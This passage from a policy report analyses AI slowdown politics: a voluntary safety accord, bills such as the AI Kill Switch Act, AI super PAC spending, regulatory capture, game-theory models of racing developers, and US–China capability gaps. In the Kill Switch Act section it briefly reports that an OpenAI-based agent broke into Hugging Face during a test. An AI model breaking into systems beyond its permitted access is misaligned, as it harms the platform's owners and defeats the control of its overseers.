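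None of this limits how fast a company may develop AI. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as intended, so if the company never planned to stop training at some level of danger, the auditor has no such limit to check. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord names no common auditor or standard testing method. It creates no new legal duties, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), although Trump has called it "morally binding". ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord* quotes him praising the companies for their "tremendous self-policing".

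The accord could still delay a particular model if an auditor found a broken control and the board insisted on fixing it before training continued. It also acknowledges that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time, which gives legislators a text that the companies have already accepted. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that a single company abandoning its voluntary promises would be enough to put the public at risk.

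On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Two days after the November elections, the Justice Department created a task force to stop foreign actors and fraudsters from compromising or misusing American AI, as Novak reports in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*. Trump will evidently accept safeguards that slow development only slightly, but he has not accepted any that would make an American company wait.

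### Armed forces and intelligence agencies

Military and intelligence officials have reason to move fast, because they want better AI than their adversaries have, but also to be careful, because they want systems that obey orders and can't be stolen. They influence the pace of AI progress through what they buy, what they keep secret and what they advise the president. The director of national intelligence is in charge of the Force, which now gives them a formal place near the centre of AI policy.

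Theft is the national security concern most likely to lead to a slowdown. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin considers it entirely possible that China is already stealing the weights of American models. He suggests that Congress could require companies to secure their weights before training more powerful models. Such a law would act as a pause until companies met the standard, and even a senator unconcerned about misaligned AI could vote for it.

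Congress can also act through the defence budget process. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan effort to add limits on chip sales to China to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto. Those limits would slow Chinese developers but not American ones. Amodei wants them because he thinks a longer American lead would let companies develop their models more carefully. Officials who see the lead as valuable in itself may prefer to keep extending it.

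### Chip makers, investors and customers

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, earns more when developers build more data centres and when it can sell to more countries. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the administration for months before it agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments.

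Nvidia's closeness to the president has started to hurt the company. Huang resigned in November during a scandal with alleged links to Chinese intelligence, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump personally lobbied the directors. The episode made members of both parties more eager to restrict chip exports, and Democrats have promised to investigate both the company and the administration.

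Investors, who influence companies mainly through share prices and new funding, may see some profit in a slowdown. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) suggests that a coordinated pause would let overstretched developers concentrate on profits and give them a convenient public explanation if their models stopped improving. An investor in a leading developer might like a pause that also binds that developer's rivals, but an investor in a company trying to catch up would probably oppose it.

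Large customers want AI that is capable, dependable and cheap, and they can switch suppliers. Hot Air (2026), a conservative opinion site, reports that American companies have grown dependent on Chinese open-weight models that cost as little as one-thirtieth as much as American ones. Such customers limit how much an American developer can charge while it slows down. But customers who are happy with a cheap, slightly older model aren't demanding a more powerful one, so this group probably pushes less for speed than for low prices.

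### Election money

AI companies and their investors became large political donors in 2025 and 2026, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The first big network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 and wants light federal rules that override stricter state laws. According to HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), its biggest named donors were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who together gave $25 million, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who each gave $12.5 million in 2025.

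A rival network, Public First, started a few months later to support stricter regulation. Amodei gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that it spend none of the money on elections.

| | For lighter federal rules | For stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on congressional primaries | about $26 million | $32.1 million |
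| Spent on congressional general elections, to 20 October 2026 | about $8 million | $6.9 million |
| Main network's total after the election | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Main network's candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The first two rows come from federal filings reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. The last two come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First supplied its own total. The post-election totals are higher partly because they cover the last two weeks of the campaign and some state races.

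On either measure, donors who wanted stricter rules slightly outspent those who wanted lighter ones. This only partly contradicts the assumption that money from outside the safety community will always favour speed, because much of Public First's money comes from people who belong to that community or sell AI themselves. NDTV Profit also describes both networks as unabashed promoters of the technology.

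The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.3 million against him, and a committee backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million for him. He lost the June primary, 35% to 39%. But the victory hurt Leading the Future's standing with its donors. After protests from OpenAI's employees, Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million, and Ron Conway, another major donor, later distanced himself from the network. By late October, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

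Leading the Future's 41 wins out of 48 are weak evidence of its influence, because it gave to many candidates in safe seats. White (2026) makes this point in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, using the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which Leading the Future was modelled. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, who lost a Senate race in heavily Republican South Carolina.

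Even winning candidates may disappoint their donors. The network spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. But opponents of regulation don't need many loyal allies, because blocking a federal bill is much easier than passing one.

A donor's views on AI may also matter less than the rest of their politics. Elon Musk, who owns much of xAI's parent company, agreed with the September call to slow AI down. He spent more than $445 million on the elections, nearly four times as much as the two AI networks combined. He spent $205 million of this on a failed attempt to elect Republican Ken Paxton to the Senate, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

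### What the new Congress could do

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, with at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. If every Democrat voted for an AI bill, it would need four Republican senators to pass. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which would require 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks passing a bill is probably achievable, but overriding a veto would be hard at today's level of concern.

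The most restrictive bill comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would halt work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process is in place, and it would permanently ban superintelligence. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026). The bill would directly slow frontier AI development, but it is still in committee.

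The AI Kill Switch Act, which has sponsors in both parties, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a powerful AI system after a serious incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the bill applies only to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing. The agent ran on an unreleased model and the breach began in a test, so the bill might well not cover the incident behind it.

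The bill has two further weaknesses. It covers a system only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, which could exempt the newest models, since a model released this spring had no revenue last year. It also sets the fine for defying an emergency order at $20 million a day. Anthropic earns about $186 million a day at its third-quarter rate. A company of that size might lose more by shutting down its main model than by paying the fine, though defiance would surely have other consequences.

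The FRONTIER Act, another bill with bipartisan origins, shows how the election may have changed the debate. As introduced, it would have prevented states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two authors, now proposes a federal minimum that leaves stricter state laws in place. She also wants companies to disclose recursive self-improvement and submit to audits of it. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes. Neither version would limit how fast companies develop AI, though the audits she proposes could give a later Congress the information it would need to do so.

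### Restraint for other reasons

Many people outside the AI industry want it restrained, though they don't worry much about losing control of AI. A union may want employers to negotiate before they automate jobs, a child-safety group may want limits on chatbots, and a religious body may object to machines replacing human relationships. The White House expects some of these groups to have influence, and the Force will consult consumers, public-interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

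The state legislators behind two sweeping AI laws, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, have won seats in the U.S. House. They could ally with members such as Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who has promised to regulate chatbots and demand transparency from developers.

Whether such a coalition slows frontier AI development depends on which part of the AI business its rules affect. A ban on companion chatbots for children, or a rule that a person must approve every firing, limits what someone can do with a finished model but lets the developer train the next one as before. Such rules could eventually slow development by reducing the developer's revenue, but only to the extent that this revenue came from the forbidden uses. A rule on training, internal use of new models or total computing power affects frontier development directly, even if its supporters wanted it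 for other reasons.

Opponents of data centres are unusual because they object to something frontier AI development needs. NDTV Profit counted 43 cities that voted to restrict data centres in the November elections. Landes cites a lower figure of about 33 restrictive measures passed out of roughly 45 on the ballot. Voters' main concerns were electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. Amodei thinks hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI.

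A local ban mostly moves a data centre to another town. It would reduce the total supply of computing power only if similar bans covered most of the suitable sites, or if a state or national government adopted one. Because data centres take so long to build, and those already under construction could still open, a ban passed in November 2026 would mainly affect capacity due in 2028. That would be too late if powerful AI arrives sooner.

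Companies can also satisfy some of these opponents without slowing down. Anthropic has pledged to absorb increases in electricity prices caused by its data centres, and the White House has obtained voluntary commitments from companies on power supply, infrastructure costs and investment in local communities. Such measures may satisfy residents who objected only to the bills and the noise, but not people who fear loss of control. An alliance between the two groups is therefore more likely to last if it wins a law that covers training before companies have resolved the easier complaints.

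Public anger about one aspect of AI can still make politicians more willing to regulate another. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of siding against voters than of pro-AI spending. Landes is more cautious and points out that voting against a local data centre does not create agreement on banning frontier models. The Sanders bill will test whether anger about data centres leads to support for broader AI regulation, because it goes far beyond what most data-centre opponents have voted for.

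### Do safety rules protect the leading companies?

Critics see the AI safety community as another interest group and suspect that its proposals would protect the companies that are already ahead. It is fair to call the community an interest group, since it has donors, lobbyists and super PACs, and HR News notes that it has a transparency problem of its own. The more serious charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

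Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that regulating frontier companies with large legal teams would let them write the rules and shut everyone else out. He adds that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who would hold power over it. Hot Air claims that the outside auditors best placed to do the work have close ties to Anthropic and the movement around it, so Anthropic's associates would end up inspecting its rivals. EconoTimes says leading companies could use a voluntary pause to delay stricter laws, and expensive safety standards to keep smaller competitors from catching up.

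Amodei replies that the regulation he supports applies "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". Hot Air disputes this. It reports that sample legislation from Anthropic defines frontier models as those trained with 10²⁵ operations, about 1% of what today's largest models use and a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. If so, the rules would cover some companies well behind the leaders, and Amodei's reply is too strong. But a low threshold is weak evidence of a plot against competitors. The Sanders bill uses the same threshold, and the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban training at a tenth of it. A low threshold also allows for improvements in training methods, which let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations.

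Other parts of Amodei's proposal are hard to explain as self-protection. A company trying to protect itself would normally ask for a single federal law that overrides state laws and shields it from lawsuits if it complies. InfoCom reports that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules and companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the proposed rules. He has also asked for binding law rather than offering a voluntary pause as a substitute.

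Le Pogam's worry about officials deserves more attention than his claim that Amodei ignores them. An administration with power over training could go easy on its friends and delay its critics. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks for the power to block models to be limited to four specific risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. That is a brief response to a serious problem, especially when a president has just pressed a chip company's board to rehire its chief executive.

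The auditors' independence is easier to secure. Amodei would accept evaluators directly from the government, so Congress could choose officials with no ties to any developer. It would have to pay enough to attract people who understand the models.

Rules can favour incumbents and still slow AI. If testing costs each developer the same amount, it will hurt small companies more than large ones, and some small companies will stop developing frontier AI. The remaining companies would face less competition and could charge more. A slowdown would also need fewer companies to agree.

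## Why is it harder to slow when more companies are close to the lead?

A company that is six months ahead of its nearest rival can stop for six months, spend the time on safety, and still be level with that rival when it resumes. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was giving only his own views, called this "burning a lead" in a 2026 essay on restraint in AI development. A company with a shorter lead has less time to do this before its rival catches up.

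A company also can't use the same lead to pause twice. If its rivals keep working during the pause, a competitor will have caught up by the time it restarts, and slowing further will put it behind. The pause then leaves more companies close to the lead. The company could keep slowing anyway, perhaps because it refuses to endanger humanity even if somebody else will. Carlsmith points out that it could then put more resources into safety research that every developer can use. But the companies still in the race would continue to create the danger it was trying to avoid.

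### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled what happens to safety when every developer wants to be first. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability, *c*, which can take any value from 0 to μ with equal likelihood.
- Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
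- The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is the enmity between teams. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In this model, slowing down means choosing a higher *s*. The number μ measures how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. When μ is large, the teams differ so much in ability that skipping precautions rarely changes who wins.

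The teams are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning each picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others pick. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the outcome depends on the top two teams. Let Δ be the gap between their capabilities and *s* the leader's safety level.

1. To overtake the leader, the second team has to cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ.
2. Its AI then works with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to it.
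3. If it holds back, the leader's AI works with probability *s*. The second team values that success at 1 − *e*, so holding back is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
4. Overtaking pays if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If the lead halves, the risk rises to 85%.

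Adding teams shortens the average lead. If *n* teams draw their capabilities at random from a range of width μ, the average gap between the best and second-best teams is μ/(*n* + 1). This gap is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

Extra teams also raise the risk when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, but for a different reason. A team's safety level affects the risk of disaster only if that team wins. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less reason to be careful. All the teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many teams there are. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so this raises the team's expected payoff by ε*se*/μ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε in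 the cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*), so safety falls as the number of teams rises.

In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues find that a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/*k*, where *k* = *en* − *e* + 1, or complete safety if *x* is at least *k*. The overall probability of disaster in each case is:

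| What teams know | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − μ/(*en*) if μ < *en*; otherwise 0 |
| Only their own | 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)*k*) if μ < *k*; otherwise *k*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if μ < *e*; otherwise 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ) |

With μ set at 2, these formulas give the following risks:

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
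|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In every row of the table, the risk is higher with five teams than with two. Adding teams always raises the risk when capabilities are public. It also raises the risk when teams don't know any capabilities, including their own, once *en* exceeds μ. But more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and ability matters a great deal. At μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and with more teams, the best one is less likely to be weak.

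In the model, risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's, because a team that learns it is weak, or only just behind, has a reason to take more risk. Risk is usually higher when teams know everyone's capability than when each knows only its own, but there are exceptions. For example, with two teams, μ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 42% if teams know each other's capabilities and 56% if each knows only its own.

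Today's frontier companies are probably closest to the public case, in which each company knows how capable the others are. Anyone can test the models they release, although each can hide what it is still training. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can interfere with building the trust companies would need to agree to slow down together, so it isn't necessarily a good policy.

Judging by the model, competition could become more dangerous in the late period even if no new company joins. A company that comes second today loses some customers and can try again within months. If the first powerful AI gave its owner a lasting advantage, coming second would be far worse, which in the model means higher enmity. With two teams and public capabilities, increasing enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk from 23% to 42%.

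These percentages are not forecasts, because the model has a single finish line, no government, and teams that all agree about how dangerous the technology is. Real companies release one AI system after another, and some of their safety work makes products more reliable, which helps them compete. The relation between lead and safety is more believable than the numbers, because it depends only on a rival being willing to take more risk to get ahead.

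Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams to reduce their number, and using shared technology or common aims to reduce enmity between them. They add that teams able to coordinate could agree to be safer than they would be at equilibrium.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

How strong such an agreement would have to be depends on what each side would do if it trusted the other to slow. Stein-Perlman compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would race even then, so a promise is useless without penalties. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to slow if the other does and to race if the other races, so it needs reassurance that the other will slow but has no wish to cheat.

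Carlsmith argues that people are too quick to assume that an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. He imagines that your country and another could each build superintelligence. If yours builds it first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction. If the other does, the chance is 60%, and the other country dominates the world if humanity survives. You should clearly rush if you expect the other country to rush. But if the risk falls to 10% when neither rushes, then rushing alone adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and a better position if humanity survives may not be worth that.

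Grace made a similar argument in 2022 with a game about weapons. Each player starts with ten units of wealth and can pay one unit to build weapons. A player who builds alone takes everything the other has, but if anyone builds, there is some chance that both lose everything. She set that chance at 50% and found that each player should copy the other. With her payoffs, this holds for any chance between 45% and 90%. Below 45%, a player should always build, as in an ordinary arms race, and above 90%, a player should never build, even if the other does.

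An example with numbers invented for this report shows how the game between two AI companies changes as the danger grows. Each company values winning at 1, a win by the other at 0.3, a shared outcome at 0.65 and a catastrophe at 0. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both slow and *p* if either rushes. A company that rushes alone wins, and if both rush, each has an even chance of winning.

If both slow, each expects 0.9 × 0.65, or 0.585. If both rush, each wins or loses with equal probability, which is worth 0.65 on average if there is no catastrophe. Company A's expected values are:

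| | B slows | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 0.585 | 0.3 × (1 − *p*) |
| A rushes | 1 − *p* | 0.65 × (1 − *p*) |

If B rushes, A always does better by rushing too, because 0.65 is more than 0.3. If B slows, A gains by rushing only if 1 − *p* is greater than 0.585, which means a risk below 41.5%. Both companies prefer slowing together to racing each other if 0.585 is greater than 0.65 × (1 − *p*), which means a risk above 10%. The danger of rushing therefore determines which game they are playing:

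- Below 10%, both prefer racing, and neither wants an agreement.
- Between 10% and 41.5%, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both want an agreement, and both would gain by breaking it.
- Above 41.5%, they are in a stag hunt. Both want an agreement, and neither would gain by breaking it if the other kept to it.

A slowdown could be easier to sustain if people think AI is becoming more dangerous as it nears powerful capabilities. But a company in a stag hunt still has to be confident enough that its rival will slow. At a risk of 50%, Company A should slow only if it thinks Company B is at least 67% likely to do so. That threshold rises to 85% at a risk of 45% and falls to 15% at a risk of 80%.

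The more rivals A has, the harder it is for A to be confident that they will all slow. Suppose that the risk is 50%, that each rival has a 90% chance of slowing regardless of what the others do, and that a single rival rushing puts A in the same position as when B rushes. With three rivals, the chance that all of them slow is 73%, so A should slow too. With four, it is 66%, and A should rush. Companies could therefore fail to slow down together even if all of them are fairly trustworthy. A public agreement would help by linking their decisions, so that each company could expect the others to slow or not to slow as a group.

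The level of risk at which the stag hunt begins depends heavily on how much the companies dislike losing to each other. In the example, each company values the other's win at 0.3, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.7 in the race model. If each instead valued the other's win at 0.9 and a shared outcome at 0.95, the stag hunt would begin at a risk of only 14.5%. Two companies in the same country might hold such values if they focused on the fate of humanity instead of market share, but two rival governments would find this harder.

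Carlsmith also warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling. If each side announces that the other will obviously cheat, both will race, even if both would have been happy to slow down.

### One company that does not believe in the risk

All of this assumes the companies agree about the danger. Suppose Company B thinks the risk of catastrophe is zero whatever anyone does. If A slows, B expects 1 from rushing and 0.65 from slowing, so it rushes. If A rushes, B expects 0.65 from rushing and 0.3 from slowing, so it rushes then too. B doesn't want an agreement to slow, since it expects 0.65 whether both companies slow or both rush.

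Company A thinks that rushing carries a 60% risk. It knows that B will rush, so it expects 0.12 from slowing and 0.26 from rushing. It rushes, even though it estimates that both companies slowing would be worth more than twice as much. In this way, a single company that dismisses the danger can draw a frightened one into a race. Carlsmith observes that this situation is worse than either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

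Company A might still hold back if a second racer made a catastrophe much more likely, since each company could fail to control its own AI. Carlsmith considers this possibility, which can make slowing the best choice whatever the other side does. In the example, though, A would hold back only if its joining the race cut the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 40% to below about 18%.

Another reason not to join the race is that safety research can make a rival's AI safer too. In one of Grace's models, a rival puts all its effort into capabilities, and half of any safety work you do also benefits the rival. Working only on safety cuts your chance of finishing first from 50% to zero, but with the values she chose, it is still your best option because it gets the rival halfway to full safety. She deliberately made the other assumptions favourable to racing, with only a 7% chance that misaligned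 AI would cause doom. This result depends on the rival using the research, which a company that sees no danger may not do.

People at some leading companies say they see the danger. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has absorbed what is at stake. It reports that executives and researchers increasingly want governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field, because they don't think they can safely slow alone. This shows that some of them would prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but we can't infer from it whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, since they would ask for a joint slowdown in either case.

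A law can solve the problem in either game because it applies to companies that dismiss the danger as well as to those that fear it. Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about domestic regulation because one purpose of states is to solve coordination problems between private companies. The United States is well placed to try this, since every model to top Epoch AI's capabilities index since 2023 was American, and Chinese models were an average of seven months behind.

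### How close the companies are

The index combines results from more than 50 tests into one score for each model. A 2026 analysis by Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, the leading model changed 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held the longest lead since GPT-4's, at 98 days.

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model by about seven weeks. If a company's whole lead were seven weeks, a delay that long would use it up.

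But a developer's lead can outlast a single model's time on top, because the model that replaces it often comes from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini took first place in September 2024, and its successor o1 held it until late March 2025, so OpenAI led for more than six months while the count shows two reigns of about three months each. Globaia, a website that charts the same index, counts 12 occasions since GPT-4 on which the record passed from one company to another, or one every three or four months. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the score, however small, as a change of leader, and says that several reigns would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

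Other rankings show a close contest too. In January 2026, The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* described a three-way tie between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. All three released flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index that month.

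Users can barely tell the best models apart. The website Arena shows people two anonymous answers, asks which they prefer, and turns the votes into ratings. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) gives the ratings for 16–22 November as 1,527 for Google's best model, 1,511 for Meta's and 1,506 for Anthropic's. On this kind of scale, the 21-point gap between Google's model and Anthropic's means people choose Google's about 53% of the time.

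Companies rank differently on different tasks. No OpenAI model was in Arena's overall top ten that week, but OpenAI's newest model was fifth at building web pages, where Anthropic led Google by 55 points. A company could therefore be level with its rivals overall but well ahead at something more relevant to catastrophe, such as automating AI research. That lead might give it more time to slow than you would expect from the overall rankings.

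Rankings also leave out models that companies have not released. A company with a much better unreleased model has a longer lead than outsiders can see. But its rivals may have one too, and a company that can't tell whether they do will probably be reluctant to risk a long pause.

### Open models a few months behind

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose developers publish their weights, were an average of four months behind the frontier from January to May 2026, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. It measured the gap for each day by finding the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model.

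This test is generous, because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older leader in just 5% of simulated re-scorings. When the researchers required its actual score to be higher than the leader's, the lag grew to six months. The real lag may be longer, since open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones, and the leading companies sometimes don't release their best models.

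Open models increase the number of people who would have to cooperate for a slowdown to work. If the leading companies all stopped, open developers working at their usual pace would catch up in roughly four to six months.

### Does the field get more crowded as AI improves?

Stein-Perlman was unsure whether the number of companies close to the lead would grow, and rising costs are a good reason to doubt it. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Few organisations can pay for frontier data centres. If costs keep growing, some of today's leaders may have to drop out or merge.

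So far, though, higher spending has not reduced the number of leaders. GPT-4 had no equal for nearly a year. By the spring of 2026, four American companies had models with similar scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, with overlapping ranges of uncertainty: 159 for OpenAI, 157 for Google, 156 for Anthropic and 155 for Meta. Most of the increase in the number of leaders came early, when Anthropic and Google caught up with OpenAI. Only Meta has joined them since the three-way tie in January 2026. There are more leaders than in 2023, but there is little sign that the number keeps growing as models improve.

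Cost has been less of a barrier to followers, because matching an existing model is much cheaper than building the first one of its kind. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the index to GPT-5's 150. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about an eleventh as much computing power as training GPT-5, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. If Kimi K2.5 owes some of its score to tuning for public tests, the saving is smaller than it looks.

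Recursive self-improvement could help the leaders pull away. A company that uses its best model to build the next one, and keeps that model private, has a research tool that its rivals lack. The slightly longer lag of open models in 2026 fits this idea, but a one-month change is weak evidence. If one company did pull far ahead, it would have less competition to fear and could slow down for longer without anyone else's agreement, but whether it did so would depend on the judgment of a few people.

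Fewer developers would also mean more concentrated power. This is one of Carlsmith's main worries about restraint, because many international schemes for slowing AI would centralise its development. Competition itself may slow the field a little, since rival companies split the researchers and chips between them and duplicate work. A world with one dominant developer could therefore be easier to slow deliberately, but could move faster if nobody chose to slow it.

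A slowdown is easier to maintain if the leading companies stop before they reach a dangerous level of capability. Followers can then catch up cheaply, but going further would cost them as much as it would cost a leader, and few can afford that. An agreement among four or five companies might therefore hold for some time. If the leaders stop only after reaching the dangerous level, followers need only match existing systems to reach it too, and the agreement would soon have to include every developer able to do so.

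## If one country slows, will another overtake it?

Opponents of an American slowdown most often argue that China would keep going and take the lead. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, has said the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts," according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Amodei wants a slowdown but accepts part of this argument. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that democracies can slow only by the length of their companies' lead, because if they slowed more, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead.

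The argument gains force as AI becomes more useful to armies and economies. A country that fell six months behind when models mostly wrote text lost some sales, but one that is six months behind in AI that can break into computer networks may be exposed during that time to attacks it can't match. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. The Jamestown Foundation finds that researchers with ties to the army and defence industry have worked on ways to copy leading models without being caught. If recursive self-improvement speeds up whoever is ahead, governments will also fear that they can never regain a lost lead.

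All of this assumes that Chinese progress would continue at about the same speed if American progress slowed. That is doubtful, because Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models.

### The gap today

The gaps Epoch AI has measured since 2023 average seven months but range from four to 14. Epoch AI dates models by public release, which probably understates the American lead. The newsletter ChinaTalk adds about two months, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

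Other estimates differ on whether the gap is shrinking. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. More recently, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap could widen to nine months as the United States restricts access to chips and American companies make their models harder to copy.

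These figures all measure how long ago frontier models were as capable as Chinese models are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that the time a follower needs to reach today's frontier is a separate and more uncertain quantity. This quantity is the one that matters for a slowdown, because it depends on how much the follower can still learn from the leader.

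### How followers draft

ChinaTalk calls this kind of learning *drafting*, after the way cyclists save energy by riding close behind a leader. In AI, it means using a leader's outputs, methods or data to make progress with fewer resources.

The best-known form is *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American companies now spend more than half their computing power on techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that work. A follower can skip much of this trial and error by copying the stronger model's answers. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

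Chinese companies have done this to American models on a large scale. Anthropic reported in September that five of them had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Alibaba accounted for 151 million exchanges, which targeted software engineering and long tasks.

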